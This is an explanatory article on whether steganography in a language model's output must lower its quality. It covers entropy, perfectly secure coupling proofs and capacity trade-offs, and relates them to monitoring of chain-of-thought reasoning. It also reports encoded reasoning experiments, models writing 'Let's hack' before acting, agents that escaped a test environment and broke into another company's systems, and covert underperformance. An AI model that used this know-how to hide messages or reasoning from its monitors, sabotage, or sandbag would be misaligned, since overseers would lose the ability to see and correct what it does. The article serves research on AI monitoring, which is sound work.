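# Whether hiding information in a language model's output must lower its quality

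## What hiding information in a model's output means

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message so that an observer cannot tell there is one. People have done it with wax tablets, secret ink and digital photographs. It matters for language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, because the people who run them increasingly depend on reading the models' text to know what the models are doing. A monitor is a person or program that reads this text to catch unwanted behaviour. If a model could hide information in its output from the monitor, the monitor would be less useful than it seems. How worrying that is depends largely on how much hiding information lowers the quality of the output.

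A common intuition is that hiding information in a model's output must lower the output's quality a good deal. The strongest version of the argument is that training shapes every feature of the output that affects the score, until the output is about as good as the model can make it. Using the same words for a second purpose would then mean replacing some of them with words that serve the task less well, which would lower the score. Someone who knows how well the model ordinarily performs could notice the drop, and even if nobody were watching, further training would favour versions of the model that lose less quality this way. Roger and Greenblatt (2023) rely on part of this argument in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*. When they test defences, they count only hiding schemes that leave answer quality largely intact, on the ground that training would remove the others.

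That claim is narrower than the intuition, because it rules out hiding that lowers quality but leaves open whether all hiding does. The stronger conclusion requires assuming that each task has a single best output and that every departure from it lowers quality, but many documents have features that don't affect how well they serve their purpose. In *Stretching the Limits of Steganography*, Anderson repeats a story that Margaret Thatcher, irritated by leaks of cabinet papers in the 1980s, had ministers' word processors encode the user's identity in the spacing between words. Slightly odd spacing does not make a memo less useful. Whether a language model's text can also be changed without lowering its quality depends on how the model picks its words.

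### Sampling and entropy

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. It takes in the text so far and computes a next-token distribution, which gives each possible token's probability of coming next. A separate and much simpler step draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The two steps then repeat for the next token. Because the draws are random, the same question can produce different answers on different runs.

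Entropy measures how much those draws leave open. For a choice among options with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …),

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit. Suppose a model reaches a point in a sentence where "big" and "large" would do equally well, and gives each a probability of one half. The entropy of that choice is also one bit, and nothing about the task settles which word appears. A random number settles it. If a hidden bit settled it instead, the reader would get an equally good sentence, and someone who knew the convention would get the bit. Twenty such places in a document would hold twenty bits, enough to single out one message from a list of 1,048,576.

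A choice can hide less information when one option is much more likely than the others. If the model gives "big" a probability of 0.9 and "large" 0.1, the entropy falls to about 0.47 bits, and if only one word is possible, it is zero. For text sources with a limited memory of what came before, *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) describes a method that hides a number of bits approaching the entropy of the source, the most any method can hide without changing the text's statistics. A developer can also set a model to always take the most likely token. Its ordinary output then has no entropy, so the free bit in the synonym example disappears.

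Entropy measures only unpredictability. A model that cannot determine whether a price rose or fell may assign equal probability to "rose" and "fell". That choice has one bit of entropy, just as the choice between the synonyms does, but one of the words is wrong. The synonym case is simpler because the task score is the same whichever word the model outputs.

### The prisoners' problem

Gustavus Simmons formulated the standard setting for this problem in 1983. Alice and Bob are in prison and want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but every letter passes through the warden, who will stop the correspondence if he sees any sign of a secret. So they have to hide the plan inside letters that look innocent. Anderson explains that Simmons was thinking of sensors that the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place in each other's nuclear facilities. The sensors would report,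 for example, the number of missiles without revealing their location, and each side had to study how the other's equipment might secretly transmit the forbidden information.

In this story, Alice is the sender, Bob is the receiver and the warden is the monitor. A letter with no hidden message is called covertext, and one with a hidden message is called stegotext. Alice and Bob share a key, a secret random string that the warden does not know. *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) follows the usual convention that the warden knows everything about the method except the key. In the synonym example, a warden who knew which word stood for which bit could read the message, so Alice would first scramble it with the key. The scrambled bits look like coin flips to anyone without the key.

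Scrambling a message, as cryptography does, conceals its meaning but not its existence, which is often damaging in itself. For example, coded messages between a soldier and a hostile government are incriminating whatever their content. Cachin therefore defines the warden's job as deciding whether a letter is covertext or stegotext. The warden can err by missing a hidden message or by accusing an innocent writer. When covertext and stegotext have exactly the same probability distribution, a condition called perfect security, reading the letter gives him no advantage over guessing.

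Cachin cautions that, under this definition, a string of random bits can hide a message perfectly among other such strings, but no warden would let prisoners send each other random bits. The definition is therefore useful only if it is applied with an accurate description of ordinary letters. People have no exact description of the letters they write, and Anderson saw a danger that the warden might have a better one than Alice and Bob. A language model has such a description of its own ordinary output, because it computes the probabilities at every step.

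Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, point out that nobody has a trustworthy sample of "clean" text that a monitor could compare with a model's written reasoning. To collect one, a researcher would already have to know which reasoning contains something hidden.

A warden who alters messages as well as reading them is called active rather than passive. During the Second World War, American postal censors rephrased telegrams in case the wording carried a hidden signal. Anderson tells of a censor who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient wrote back to ask whether father was dead or deceased. Much of what follows about language models assumes a passive monitor, except where a defence involves rewriting the text.

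### Chain of thought and why people monitor it

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. In the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information passes upward through a fixed stack of layers each time the model produces a token. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a long enough series of reasoning steps cannot fit into one such pass. The model has to write an intermediate result as text and read it back in at the bottom of the stack, so the chain of thought serves as working memory for hard problems.

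Monitoring may therefore work for two reasons. A model needs to write down its reasoning on sufficiently hard tasks, and it often does so on easier ones too. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before doing roughly what they had written. The first reason is stronger, because a change in training can remove a habit the model doesn't need. But the need to write reasoning down guarantees only that the text contains some useful information, not that a human can understand it or that it includes everything relevant.

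OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes chain-of-thought monitoring as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and final outputs alone. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's estimate that its current chain-of-thought monitoring, which was not running at the time, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

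Monitoring models through their reasoning text is also becoming less reliable. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented models' poor control over their reasoning text as a safeguard. By November, OpenAI researchers reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase that control. They expected models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, sees a similar trend in monitorability, meaning how reliably a monitor can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning, actions and outputs. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many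 of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. These trends would matter less if hiding something in the reasoning text always lowered the quality of the work, because the poor work would itself be a warning.

### Three costs that are easy to confuse

Lower quality and detectability are separate effects, though the intuition treats them as one. Lower quality means a lower task score, such as fewer correct answers, code that fails more tests, or replies that users like less. Detectability means that stegotext differs from covertext in some way a monitor could pick up, whether or not the difference makes the text worse. A third effect is extra length or computation, where the finished text may be just as good and as ordinary but require more words or more processing to produce.

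A change to a text can be detectable without making the text worse. In Anderson's example, a writer hides bits by swapping "is able" and "can". Suppose she normally writes "can" nine times out of ten, and the hidden message reduces that to five. Over a hundred such choices, a warden would expect about ninety uses of "can", give or take three, but would find about fifty. He would catch her even though each sentence is still fine.

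Output can also be worse without being detectably so. Two sources of text with exactly the same distribution must have the same average score, so a real fall in the average always comes with some statistical difference. But detecting that difference requires knowing what the model would otherwise have scored, and a monitor often has no way to find out. A wrong answer from a model that could have done better looks much like one from a model that could not. In its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI concedes that it would probably be unable to catch covert underperformance reliably. That concession concerns deliberately poor work rather than hidden messages, but it still shows that a loss of quality need not lead to detection.

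Hiding information can take extra effort that doesn't show in the result. Anderson imagines a letter writer who redrafts a sentence whenever it carries the wrong hidden bit, which is about every other sentence. Bob and the warden both see only the final draft. A monitor might notice the extra work if it could measure the time or computation spent, but it would not notice from the text alone. The defender sometimes uses extra computation too. *Monitoring Monitorability* shows experimentally that a smaller model reasoning at greater length can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, but uses more computation overall.

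### Passing a message and reasoning in code

*Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* distinguishes passing encoded messages from performing encoded reasoning, and this distinction affects how widely any piece of evidence applies. When passing a message, the sender already has the information and only needs to get it past the monitor to a recipient, such as another model or a person. The visible text can be about anything.

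In encoded reasoning, the model writes to itself. It reasons through text whose apparent meaning does not reveal that reasoning, and then uses the result later. The hidden content therefore has to help the model compute its answer, and a model that does this badly will get more answers wrong even if its cover text is flawless. According to *NEST*, this is difficult because the model must compute an intermediate result and, at the same time, fit it into a coherent text that answers an unrelated question. The key is also less straightforward, because the model does not need to agree on a code with itself beforehand, and the developer who monitors it usually has a copy of the same model.

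A model may also reason in its internal activations without writing that reasoning down. This can escape a monitor that reads the chain of thought, but it hides nothing in the output, so it doesn't bear on whether hiding information there lowers quality.

An early demonstration of encoded reasoning by Roger and Greenblatt shows what "useful computation" means here. They gave GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, a task in which it had to work out a user's political leaning from indirect clues before choosing an answer the user would like. The model did poorly without an intermediate step, but better when they trained it to encode the result of that step in harmless-looking wording. To check whether the gain came merely from writing more words before answering, they also trained a version that used the same wording chosen at random. It did no better than a model that answered directly, so the gain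 came from the information encoded in the wording. In two of the six training runs, however, the model failed to learn to use the encoded step accurately.

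## The proof that a hidden message can leave the output unchanged

In the synonym example, a hidden bit replaced a coin flip without making the sentence worse. This was easy because "big" and "large" each had a probability of exactly one half, but next-token probabilities are rarely equal. If they are 0.7 and 0.3, letting a hidden bit choose the word would make the rarer word appear half the time, and anyone counting words could notice. *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues, 2023) proves that a sender can avoid this for any distribution she knows exactly. The proof is short and builds on a definition of security that Cachin proposed in 1998.

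### Cachin's measure of security

Let P_C(x) be the probability that ordinary output is the text x, and P_S(x) the probability that x appears when the sender is hiding something. Cachin measures the gap between the two distributions by the KL divergence

D(C‖S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂ [P_C(x) / P_S(x)],

where the sum runs over every possible text x. The ratio inside the logarithm is the warden's evidence. If x is twice as likely to come from an innocent writer as from one with a secret, the logarithm is one bit in favour of innocence, and the divergence is the average of this evidence over innocent texts. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree on every text. A scheme is ε-secure if the divergence is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero.

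Anderson's writer normally picks "can" nine times out of ten, but picks it half the time when hiding bits. The divergence is about 0.53 bits per choice. Divergences of independent choices add, so a hundred choices give a divergence of about 53 bits.

The number ε limits how well any warden can detect hidden messages. Cachin shows that a warden who never accuses an innocent writer must miss at least a fraction 2^(−ε) of these messages, or about 93 per cent when ε is 0.1. When ε is zero, a warden can do no better than guess.

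The divergence has to be measured over the whole text. For long sequences, Cachin also proposed dividing it by the number of symbols. Wang and Moulin object in *Perfectly Secure Steganography* (2008) that this average can shrink to zero while the total keeps growing, in which case the warden eventually makes almost no mistakes. For example, a divergence of a thousandth of a bit per token adds up to 100 bits over 100,000 tokens.

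Cachin's model also allows for outside circumstances that everyone knows, such as the weather or a news report, and requires the two distributions to match given those circumstances. With a language model, the prompt is such a circumstance, so perfect security means that, for each prompt, replies with a hidden message have the same distribution as replies without one.

### The two theorems

Alice first scrambles her message by writing it as a string of bits and flipping each bit for which the key has a 1. If the key bits are fair coin flips that nobody has used before, the result is also a string of fair coin flips, whatever the message was. Cryptographers call this string the ciphertext. Bob has the same key, so he can flip the same bits back. Alice must then turn the ciphertext, a random string X, into a text S that has the distribution of ordinary text.

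A coupling is a joint distribution of two random variables that leaves each one's own distribution unchanged. It can be written as a table with a row for each possible ciphertext, a column for each possible text, and the probability of each pair in the corresponding cell. Each row adds up to the probability of its ciphertext, and each column to the ordinary probability of its text. Alice finds the row for her ciphertext and draws a text at random, with probabilities proportional to the entries in that row.

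Schroeder de Witt and colleagues first prove that a procedure is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling in this way. Each direction takes only a few lines to prove.

Suppose Alice uses a coupling. The probability that she has ciphertext x and sends text c is the entry in cell (x, c). The probability that she sends c is the sum of the column for c. By the definition of a coupling, that sum is the ordinary probability of c. Since this holds for every c, stegotext and covertext have the same distribution.

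Suppose instead that Alice has some perfectly secure procedure, however it works. We can make a table in which cell (x, c) holds the probability that the ciphertext is x and the output is c. Each row adds up to the probability of its ciphertext, because every ciphertext leads to some output. Each column adds up to the probability that the procedure outputs c, which equals the ordinary probability of c because the procedure is perfectly secure. The table is therefore a coupling of the ciphertext distribution and the ordinary output distribution.

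This second direction extends the result to every method of hiding a message that leaves the distribution of the text unchanged, including methods not yet invented. Any such method amounts to a coupling and so has a coupling's limits.

A text can carry a message and still have exactly its usual distribution because that distribution is an average over all possible ciphertexts. For any one ciphertext, Alice's choice of text is far from ordinary and may not be random at all. Bob can use this to recover the message because he has the key. The warden doesn't know the key, so every ciphertext is equally likely to him, and the text has its usual distribution as far as he can tell.

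The second theorem concerns how much the text can carry. The measure is mutual information, the number of bits by which seeing the text reduces Bob's uncertainty about the ciphertext:

I(X;S) = H(X) + H(S) − H(X,S).

Here H(X) and H(S) are the entropies of the ciphertext and the text, and H(X,S) is the entropy of the pair, computed from the cells of the table. The length of the ciphertext fixes H(X), and perfect security fixes H(S) at the entropy of ordinary text. Alice can change only H(X,S), so the mutual information is largest exactly when the joint entropy is smallest. The perfectly secure procedures that carry the most information are therefore the minimum-entropy couplings.

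At the other extreme, Alice could ignore her ciphertext and write an ordinary text. This is also a coupling, in which the ciphertext and the text are independent, and it is perfectly secure. But its joint entropy is H(X) + H(S), so the mutual information is zero. Every other perfectly secure procedure has mutual information between zero and that of the minimum-entropy coupling, and none can carry more information than the entropy of the text.

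### Two worked examples

Suppose the model is about to choose among three tokens, A, B and C, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The entropy of this choice is 1.5 bits. Alice has two ciphertext bits, so there are four possible strings, each with probability 1/4. This table is a minimum-entropy coupling:

| Ciphertext | A (1/2) | B (1/4) | C (1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
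| 10 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The columns add up to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the tokens appear exactly as often as they would without a message. The table has four non-zero cells of 1/4 each, so the joint entropy is 2 bits, and the mutual information is 2 + 1.5 − 2 = 1.5 bits. Counting what Bob learns gives the same result. Half the time he receives A and learns only that the first bit is 0. Otherwise he receives B or C and learns both bits. On average he learns 1.5 bits, which is the token's whole entropy.

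The second example fits less well. There are two tokens, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and an entropy of about 0.88 bits. Alice has a single ciphertext bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The best she can do is this:

| Ciphertext | A (0.7) | B (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

If her bit is 0, she sends A. If it is 1, she can't always send B, because B would then appear half the time instead of three times in ten. So she sends A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6. When Bob receives B, he knows that the bit is 1. When he receives A, the bit is probably 0, but two times in seven it is 1. The joint entropy is about 1.49 bits, so the mutual information is 1 + 0.88 − 1.49, or about 0.40 bits, which is less than half of the 0.88 bits the token could carry.

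The missing 0.49 bits are the randomness in Alice's extra draw. The draw keeps the frequencies right, but its result is unrelated to the message, so it is noise to Bob. She needs it because two halves can't make 0.7 and 0.3 unless one of them is split.

Alice can convey more by coupling the same token to a longer string of ciphertext, because she can divide the possible strings in proportions closer to the token's probabilities. With ten bits, she can assign 716 of the 1,024 possible strings to A and 307 to B, so she has to draw at random only for the one that remains. The token then conveys nearly all of its 0.88 bits. Bob learns that the string belongs to a group of about 717 or a group of about 307, though he can't be certain of any one of its ten bits. Each later token divides the group again until one string is left. Ten such tokens can convey close to 8.8 bits when coupled together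 to a long ciphertext, compared with about 4 bits when each is coupled separately to a single bit.

Finding the exact minimum-entropy coupling is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for large tables. But Compton, Katz and colleagues (2023), in *Minimum-Entropy Coupling Approximation Guarantees Beyond the Majorization Barrier*, proved that a simple greedy method always comes within about 0.53 bits of the minimum when it couples two distributions, however large they are. Half a bit is most of the entropy of a single token, but a trivial part of a text with thousands of bits of entropy. A table for entire texts would be far too big to write down, so practical methods work through the text a token at a time. Sokota, Sam and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions*, show that the result is still an exact coupling.

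Any table with the right row and column totals is perfectly secure, even if its entropy is not the lowest possible. An imperfect approximation therefore only reduces the number of bits Alice can hide.

### What follows for quality

A grader is anything that takes a text and returns a score: a set of software tests, an answer key, a person with a rating form, or another model. The probability that a text scores 8 out of 10 is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts the grader would give an 8. If each text has the same probability in stegotext as in covertext, these sums are also the same, so the scores have the same average, the same spread and the same share of disastrous failures.

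Cachin states a more general fact, that processing two random texts in the same way can never increase the divergence between them. If the divergence starts at zero, it stays at zero, so there is no loss of quality for a grader to find. This holds even if the grader is inconsistent and might give the same text a 7 or an 8 depending on mood, as long as the mood doesn't depend on the hidden message.

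The proof answers the argument that training leaves no room for the same words to also carry a hidden message. A model that samples its output assigns probabilities to the possible words, and a random number determines which one is chosen. A coupling replaces the random number without changing the probabilities. Text with a hidden message and text without one would also receive rewards with the same distribution, so training on those rewards would not, on average, push the model away from hiding messages.

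An individual reply can still turn out badly. When a model is undecided between "rose" and "fell", a hidden bit will select the wrong word half the time, but so would an ordinary random draw, so the average score is the same. The theorems compare output containing a hidden message only with ordinary output from the same model at the same settings. A developer who could get higher scores by sampling less randomly gives up those gains by keeping the randomness, and the theorems don't measure that loss.

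If two distributions over whole texts are identical, faults such as a wandering argument or a change of tone are equally common in both. *A Content-Preserving Secure Linguistic Steganography* (2025) nevertheless warns that relying on zero divergence can give a "false sense of perfect protection", because matching distributions may not account for discrepancies at a higher level of the text. Taken literally, this can't be right, but it makes sense if the sender has matched the wrong distribution. Text that perfectly matches a weak model's output will still look strange to a warden who expects letters from a person.

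### What the proof assumes

Each assumption of the proof does a different job, and they fail in different ways.

**A fresh secret key** makes the ciphertext uniformly random, which the rows of the table depend on. Without the key, any pattern in the message would carry over into the text. In the first example above, if the message's bit pairs began with 0 more often than with 1, token A would appear more than half the time.

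A more direct problem is that, if Bob has no key, a developer monitoring its own model can read the message as easily as he can. Bob decodes by running the model on the same prompt, working out the coupling at each token and checking which ciphertexts fit the text he received, and the developer can do all of this too.

*Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* describes schemes that need no key, but they require the hidden bits to look like random noise already. An observer can extract the bits but can't tell whether they are a message or the noise that ordinary text would have yielded. The usual way to make a message look like noise is to encrypt it, and the one-time pad that the paper suggests for this needs a key. *Public Key Steganography* states that in information-theoretic models such as Cachin's, secure steganography is impossible between two parties who share no secret. This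 is a serious obstacle for a model trying to get a message past its own developer, because the developer also has any key in the model's weights or prompt, although the developer may not know where to look.

The key also has to be new each time. If Alice hides the same message twice with the same key and prompt, the ciphertext is the same both times. Her own random draws have little effect under a good coupling, so the text will be nearly the same too, and in the first example the token would be identical. An ordinary model choosing among those three tokens would pick the same one ten times in a row only about once in a thousand attempts. A monitor who repeats a prompt ten times and gets ten identical replies therefore has good reason to be suspicious, even though each reply is ordinary on its own.

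Quality can suffer here too. Someone who asks for ten drafts so they can keep the best one will get ten copies of the same draft. The average score of a draft is unchanged, but the score of the best of ten falls.

Developers of watermarks, hidden marks that let a company recognise text from its own model, have run into the same difficulty. *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* (2024) distinguishes between preserving the distribution of a single token, of one whole reply, and of many replies taken together. With the existing ways of choosing keys, some key will eventually recur if people query the model often enough. The watermark then changes the distribution of many replies taken together, even if it preserves the distribution of each reply on its own.

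The proof requires random sampling that the sender, Alice, controls. If the model always takes the most likely token, she has no random number to replace, and if someone else runs the sampling, she can't replace the number. The proofs for working schemes make this requirement explicit. *STEAD* (2026), for example, is a scheme for diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. Its security proof relies on changing only the sampling function and leaving the model's predicted probabilities intact.

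A person who runs a model on her own computer controls the sampling, but when a model runs on a developer's servers, the developer's software draws each token from the probabilities the model computes. To get the effect of a coupling, the model would have to change the probabilities themselves, making "big" nearly certain for one value of the secret bit and "large" nearly certain for the other. Averaged over random secret bits, each word would still appear half the time, so the text alone would not reveal that anything was hidden. But a monitor that also recorded the probabilities would find one word nearly certain where the model normally gives both words equal probability. Cachin's definition covers only what the warden sees in the letter, while a developer can see much more, including these probabilities.

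The proof assumes that Alice knows the covertext distribution exactly, because she needs it to get the column totals right. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues admit that this is often unrealistic. Generative models still approximate complicated distributions imperfectly, and normal content changes over time, though they add that this also makes the warden's job harder. The assumption is much easier to satisfy when the covertext is the model's own output than when it is supposed to be human writing, where any error leaves a difference that a warden could find with enough text.

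Bob also needs to know the distribution, because he has to rebuild Alice's tables. In practice, he must have the same model, sampling settings and prompt.

The proof also assumes that the text arrives unaltered. Each table depends on all the tokens before it, so if somebody changes one word on the way, for instance by paraphrasing, Bob will compute different tables from that point on and decode nonsense. Unlike breaking the other assumptions, breaking this one doesn't expose Alice or make her text worse. It only prevents Bob from recovering the message.

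### Earlier proofs and a weaker guarantee

Before 2023, the known perfectly secure schemes either needed sources of text simpler than a language model or could hide only very short messages. Cachin's strings of random bits are the simplest source. Another early scheme works for any kind of text. Alice and Bob agree on a function that turns each text into a short code, and Alice searches a collection of innocent texts for one whose code is her message. Wang and Moulin point out that this search is impractical for all but the shortest messages.

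The proof assumes that the symbols of the covertext are independent and identically distributed. The scheme takes a code that keeps the frequency of each symbol unchanged and shuffles the positions of the symbols with a secret permutation. The result is provably perfectly secure. Earlier schemes of this kind hid fewer and fewer bits per symbol as the text grew longer, but this one maintains a positive rate, even against an active warden who can make only limited changes to the text.

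Ryabko and Ryabko's *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* shows that Alice doesn't need to know the source's distribution if its symbols are independent. Suppose the source produces a and then b. Because the symbols are independent, ab is as likely as ba, whatever the probabilities of a and b, so Alice can let a secret bit decide the order. If the source produces aa, she sends it unchanged and hides nothing. The paper extends the idea from pairs to long blocks, and from independent symbols to sources where each symbol depends on a limited number of earlier ones. It also says that natural language often violates this limit on dependence. The coupling theorem doesn't need the limit, but it requires Alice to know the distribution.

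Another practical drawback of perfect security is that the key must be as long as everything Alice will ever hide. Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, in *Provably Secure Steganography* (2009), replace it with a weaker standard that a short key can meet. In their game, a black box produces either stegotext or covertext, and the warden must say which. He may choose the hidden messages himself. His advantage is the difference between how often he answers "stegotext" when the box produces stegotext and how often he does so when it produces covertext. A scheme is computationally secure if this advantage is negligible for every warden with a realistic amount of computing time. A warden with unlimited time might still succeed, for example by trying every possible key.

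The proof shows that Alice can hide a message without changing the output if and only if one-way functions exist and she can sample ordinary text. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on their existence. They allow Alice to stretch a short key into a long string that no feasible computation can distinguish from coin flips. She also keeps a counter that never repeats, so that she doesn't use the same part of the string twice.

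Alice needs only samples here, not the probabilities themselves. In the more efficient of Hopper and colleagues' two schemes, she keeps drawing ordinary texts until the key maps one of them to the bits she wants to send. The text is as good as any other, but hiding ten bits in a block takes about a thousand draws, and hiding twenty takes about a million. They prove that no scheme that works for every source and relies on samples alone can do much better. A coupling avoids this repeated drawing because it uses the probabilities directly. Hopper and colleagues warn that their security proof holds only if the samples are perfect. A person can't really write the same letter again independently of the first attempt, and a warden could exploit that.

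Computational security is a weaker standard, but it supports almost the same conclusion about quality. If a program that runs in a reasonable time gave stegotext a noticeably lower average score than covertext, the warden could use it to tell them apart, which contradicts computational security. So no feasible automatic grader can find more than a negligible loss. This standard matters most in practice because, according to *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (Pang and Bai, 2026), it is what current provably secure schemes for language models guarantee.

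### Who carries out the procedure

In all of these proofs, Alice is a person or program that uses a source of text. When Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested their method on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, a separate program on an ordinary processor did the coupling that hid the message. GPT-2 only supplied the probabilities, as it would for any other purpose.

Without the program, a model would have to encode the hidden message itself as it writes. It would need an accurate estimate of its own next-token probabilities, a key that its monitor lacks, and a way to track which ciphertexts remain possible after each token. The theorems do not account for this computation. A real model would have to do it with the same layers it uses for the task, so its task score might fall even though a perfect encoder would leave the score unchanged.

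The theorems also don't show whether a model would try to hide a message. If the scores have the same distribution with and without a message, training on scores alone neither encourages nor discourages hiding one. The theorems assume that the message exists before the writing begins, so they don't cover encoded reasoning either.

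## How much can be hidden at a given task score

A coupling keeps the whole distribution of the output fixed, and therefore the average score. A sender who cares only about the score has more freedom, because many different distributions have the same average score. She can also accept a slightly lower score to hide more bits. For each minimum average score V, let C(V) be the largest number of hidden bits per token that a receiver can recover while the average stays at V or above. This is the covert capacity at fixed quality. If hiding always lowered quality, C(V) would be zero when V is the best score the model can reach.

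### A question with four answers

Suppose a question has four possible answers, which a grader scores 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.5. The sender picks one, the receiver sees it, and they repeat this with many similar questions. The average score depends only on how often the sender picks each answer. The receiver can't learn more from an answer than its entropy, and the sender can get as close to that limit as she likes by spreading a long message over many questions. C(V) is therefore the highest entropy she can reach with an average score of at least V.

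If she accepts no loss of score, she can use only the two answers that score 1, so the amount she can hide is the entropy of her choice between them. That entropy is highest, at 1 bit, when she uses them equally often. With k equally good best answers, the maximum is log₂ k bits, which is zero when there is only one. The common intuition that hiding information must lower quality is therefore correct only for tasks with exactly one best output.

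If she accepts some loss, she should use the weaker answers too, but less often. At the best set of probabilities, shifting a little probability between any two answers must trade entropy for score at the same rate. Otherwise, she could combine shifts to gain entropy at the same average score. Each probability is therefore proportional to exp(β × score), where a larger β gives the score more weight. With β = 10, the probabilities are about 0.421, 0.421, 0.155 and 0.003, the entropy is about 1.49 bits, and the average loss is about 0.017.

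| Weight on the score (β) | Hidden bits per answer | Average loss of score |
|---|---|---|
| No loss allowed | 1.00 | 0 |
| 20 | 1.28 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 1.49 | 0.017 |
| 5 | 1.70 | 0.038 |
| 0 (all answers equally likely) | 2.00 | 0.150 |

One bit can be hidden without lowering the task score. The next 0.28 bits lower the score by 0.006, while the last 0.30 lower it by about 0.11. A rarely used answer conveys a lot of information when it appears, and its rarity keeps the average loss small.

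Because of the same effect, a model can hide information with little loss in score even when a task has a single best answer. Suppose the best answer scores 1 and the next best scores 0.9. Using the second one time in a hundred hides about 0.08 bits per answer, so a thousand answers could hold about 80 bits while the average score fell from 1 to 0.999. Using it 11 times in a hundred would hide half a bit per answer and lower the average score to 0.989.

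### Choices that affect later choices

A text consists of many choices, and an early one can change which later ones are good. Wu, Chen and Gündüz (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, work out the trade-off for a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. At each step the agent chooses an action, receives a reward, and moves to a new state at random. The reward and the probabilities of each new state depend on the current state and the action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

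In their version, the receiver sees the states but not the actions. The environment then works like a noisy telephone line, with the agent's action going in at one end and the next state coming out at the other. Their first theorem gives the capacity when reward doesn't matter:

C = max I(X; S⁺ | S),

where the maximum is over all policies, and the mutual information is between the action X and the next state S⁺, given the current state S. The agent could let its action probabilities depend on the whole history, but the theorem shows that this would not raise the capacity.

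The second theorem adds the reward. Let w(s, x) be the long-run share of steps on which the agent is in state s and takes action x. These shares must add up to one, and the process must enter each state as often as it leaves it. The capacity at reward V is then the largest mutual information for which

Σ w(s, x) r(s, x) ≥ V,

where r(s, x) is the reward. The constraints are linear in w and the mutual information is concave, which makes this a convex programme. Such a problem has no false peaks where a search could get stuck, so a computer can solve it reliably. C(V) is concave too. If one policy hides 0.2 bits per step and another hides 0.6, some policy earns the average of their two rewards and hides at least 0.4.

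The smallest of their three test games, Lucky Wheel, is simple enough to work out by hand. A wheel has three regions, worth 5, −5 and 0 points per step. The player turns it clockwise or anticlockwise, and the pointer moves one region in that direction four times out of five and otherwise stays put. The best policy is to move toward the 5 from either of the other regions, and toward the 0 from the 5. This averages 2.5 points per step, but the direction is fixed in each region, so it can't carry a message. A player who picks directions by flipping a coin averages 0 points but can send the maximum of 0.8 bits per step, because the receiver learns the direction whenever the pointer moves. A player who takes the worse direction one time in ten can send about 0.38 bits per step, nearly half the maximum, and averages about 1.91 points, a loss of less than a quarter of the best policy's reward.

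These capacities are limits for very long messages. To see what is achievable with short messages, Wu and colleagues trained two small neural networks, one to turn messages into actions and one to decode the resulting states. The training penalised both decoding errors and departures from a target policy. When the penalty for departures was large, the networks in Lucky Wheel reproduced the best policy, but the receiver got half the bits wrong, no better than guessing.

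Sending a message reduced the reward by very different amounts in the other two games. In Catch the Ball, the player moves a board to catch falling balls, and the best average reward was 1.66. In a version where every move succeeded, the networks sent one bit every five steps without error at a reward of 1.5. When the researchers tolerated one wrong bit in ten thousand, the reward rose to 1.6, about 4 per cent below the best. In Erratic Robot, a robot collects goods on a small grid and sometimes moves a step too far. Sending bits at the same rate without error reduced its reward from 0.753 to 0.45, about 40 per cent. The games differ both in noise and in how many harmless choices they offer, and the experiments don't separate the effects of these two differences.

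Wu and colleagues also tried a random target policy for Lucky Wheel, which chose one direction 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. The networks could send messages while scoring almost as well as that policy. About three bits in a thousand were wrong at one bit every five steps, but about four in ten were wrong at one bit every three steps. This is far short of the theoretical limit, which by their own formula is about 0.7 bits per step for this policy. The random policy also scores less than the best one even with no hidden message, because randomness lowers the score in this game.

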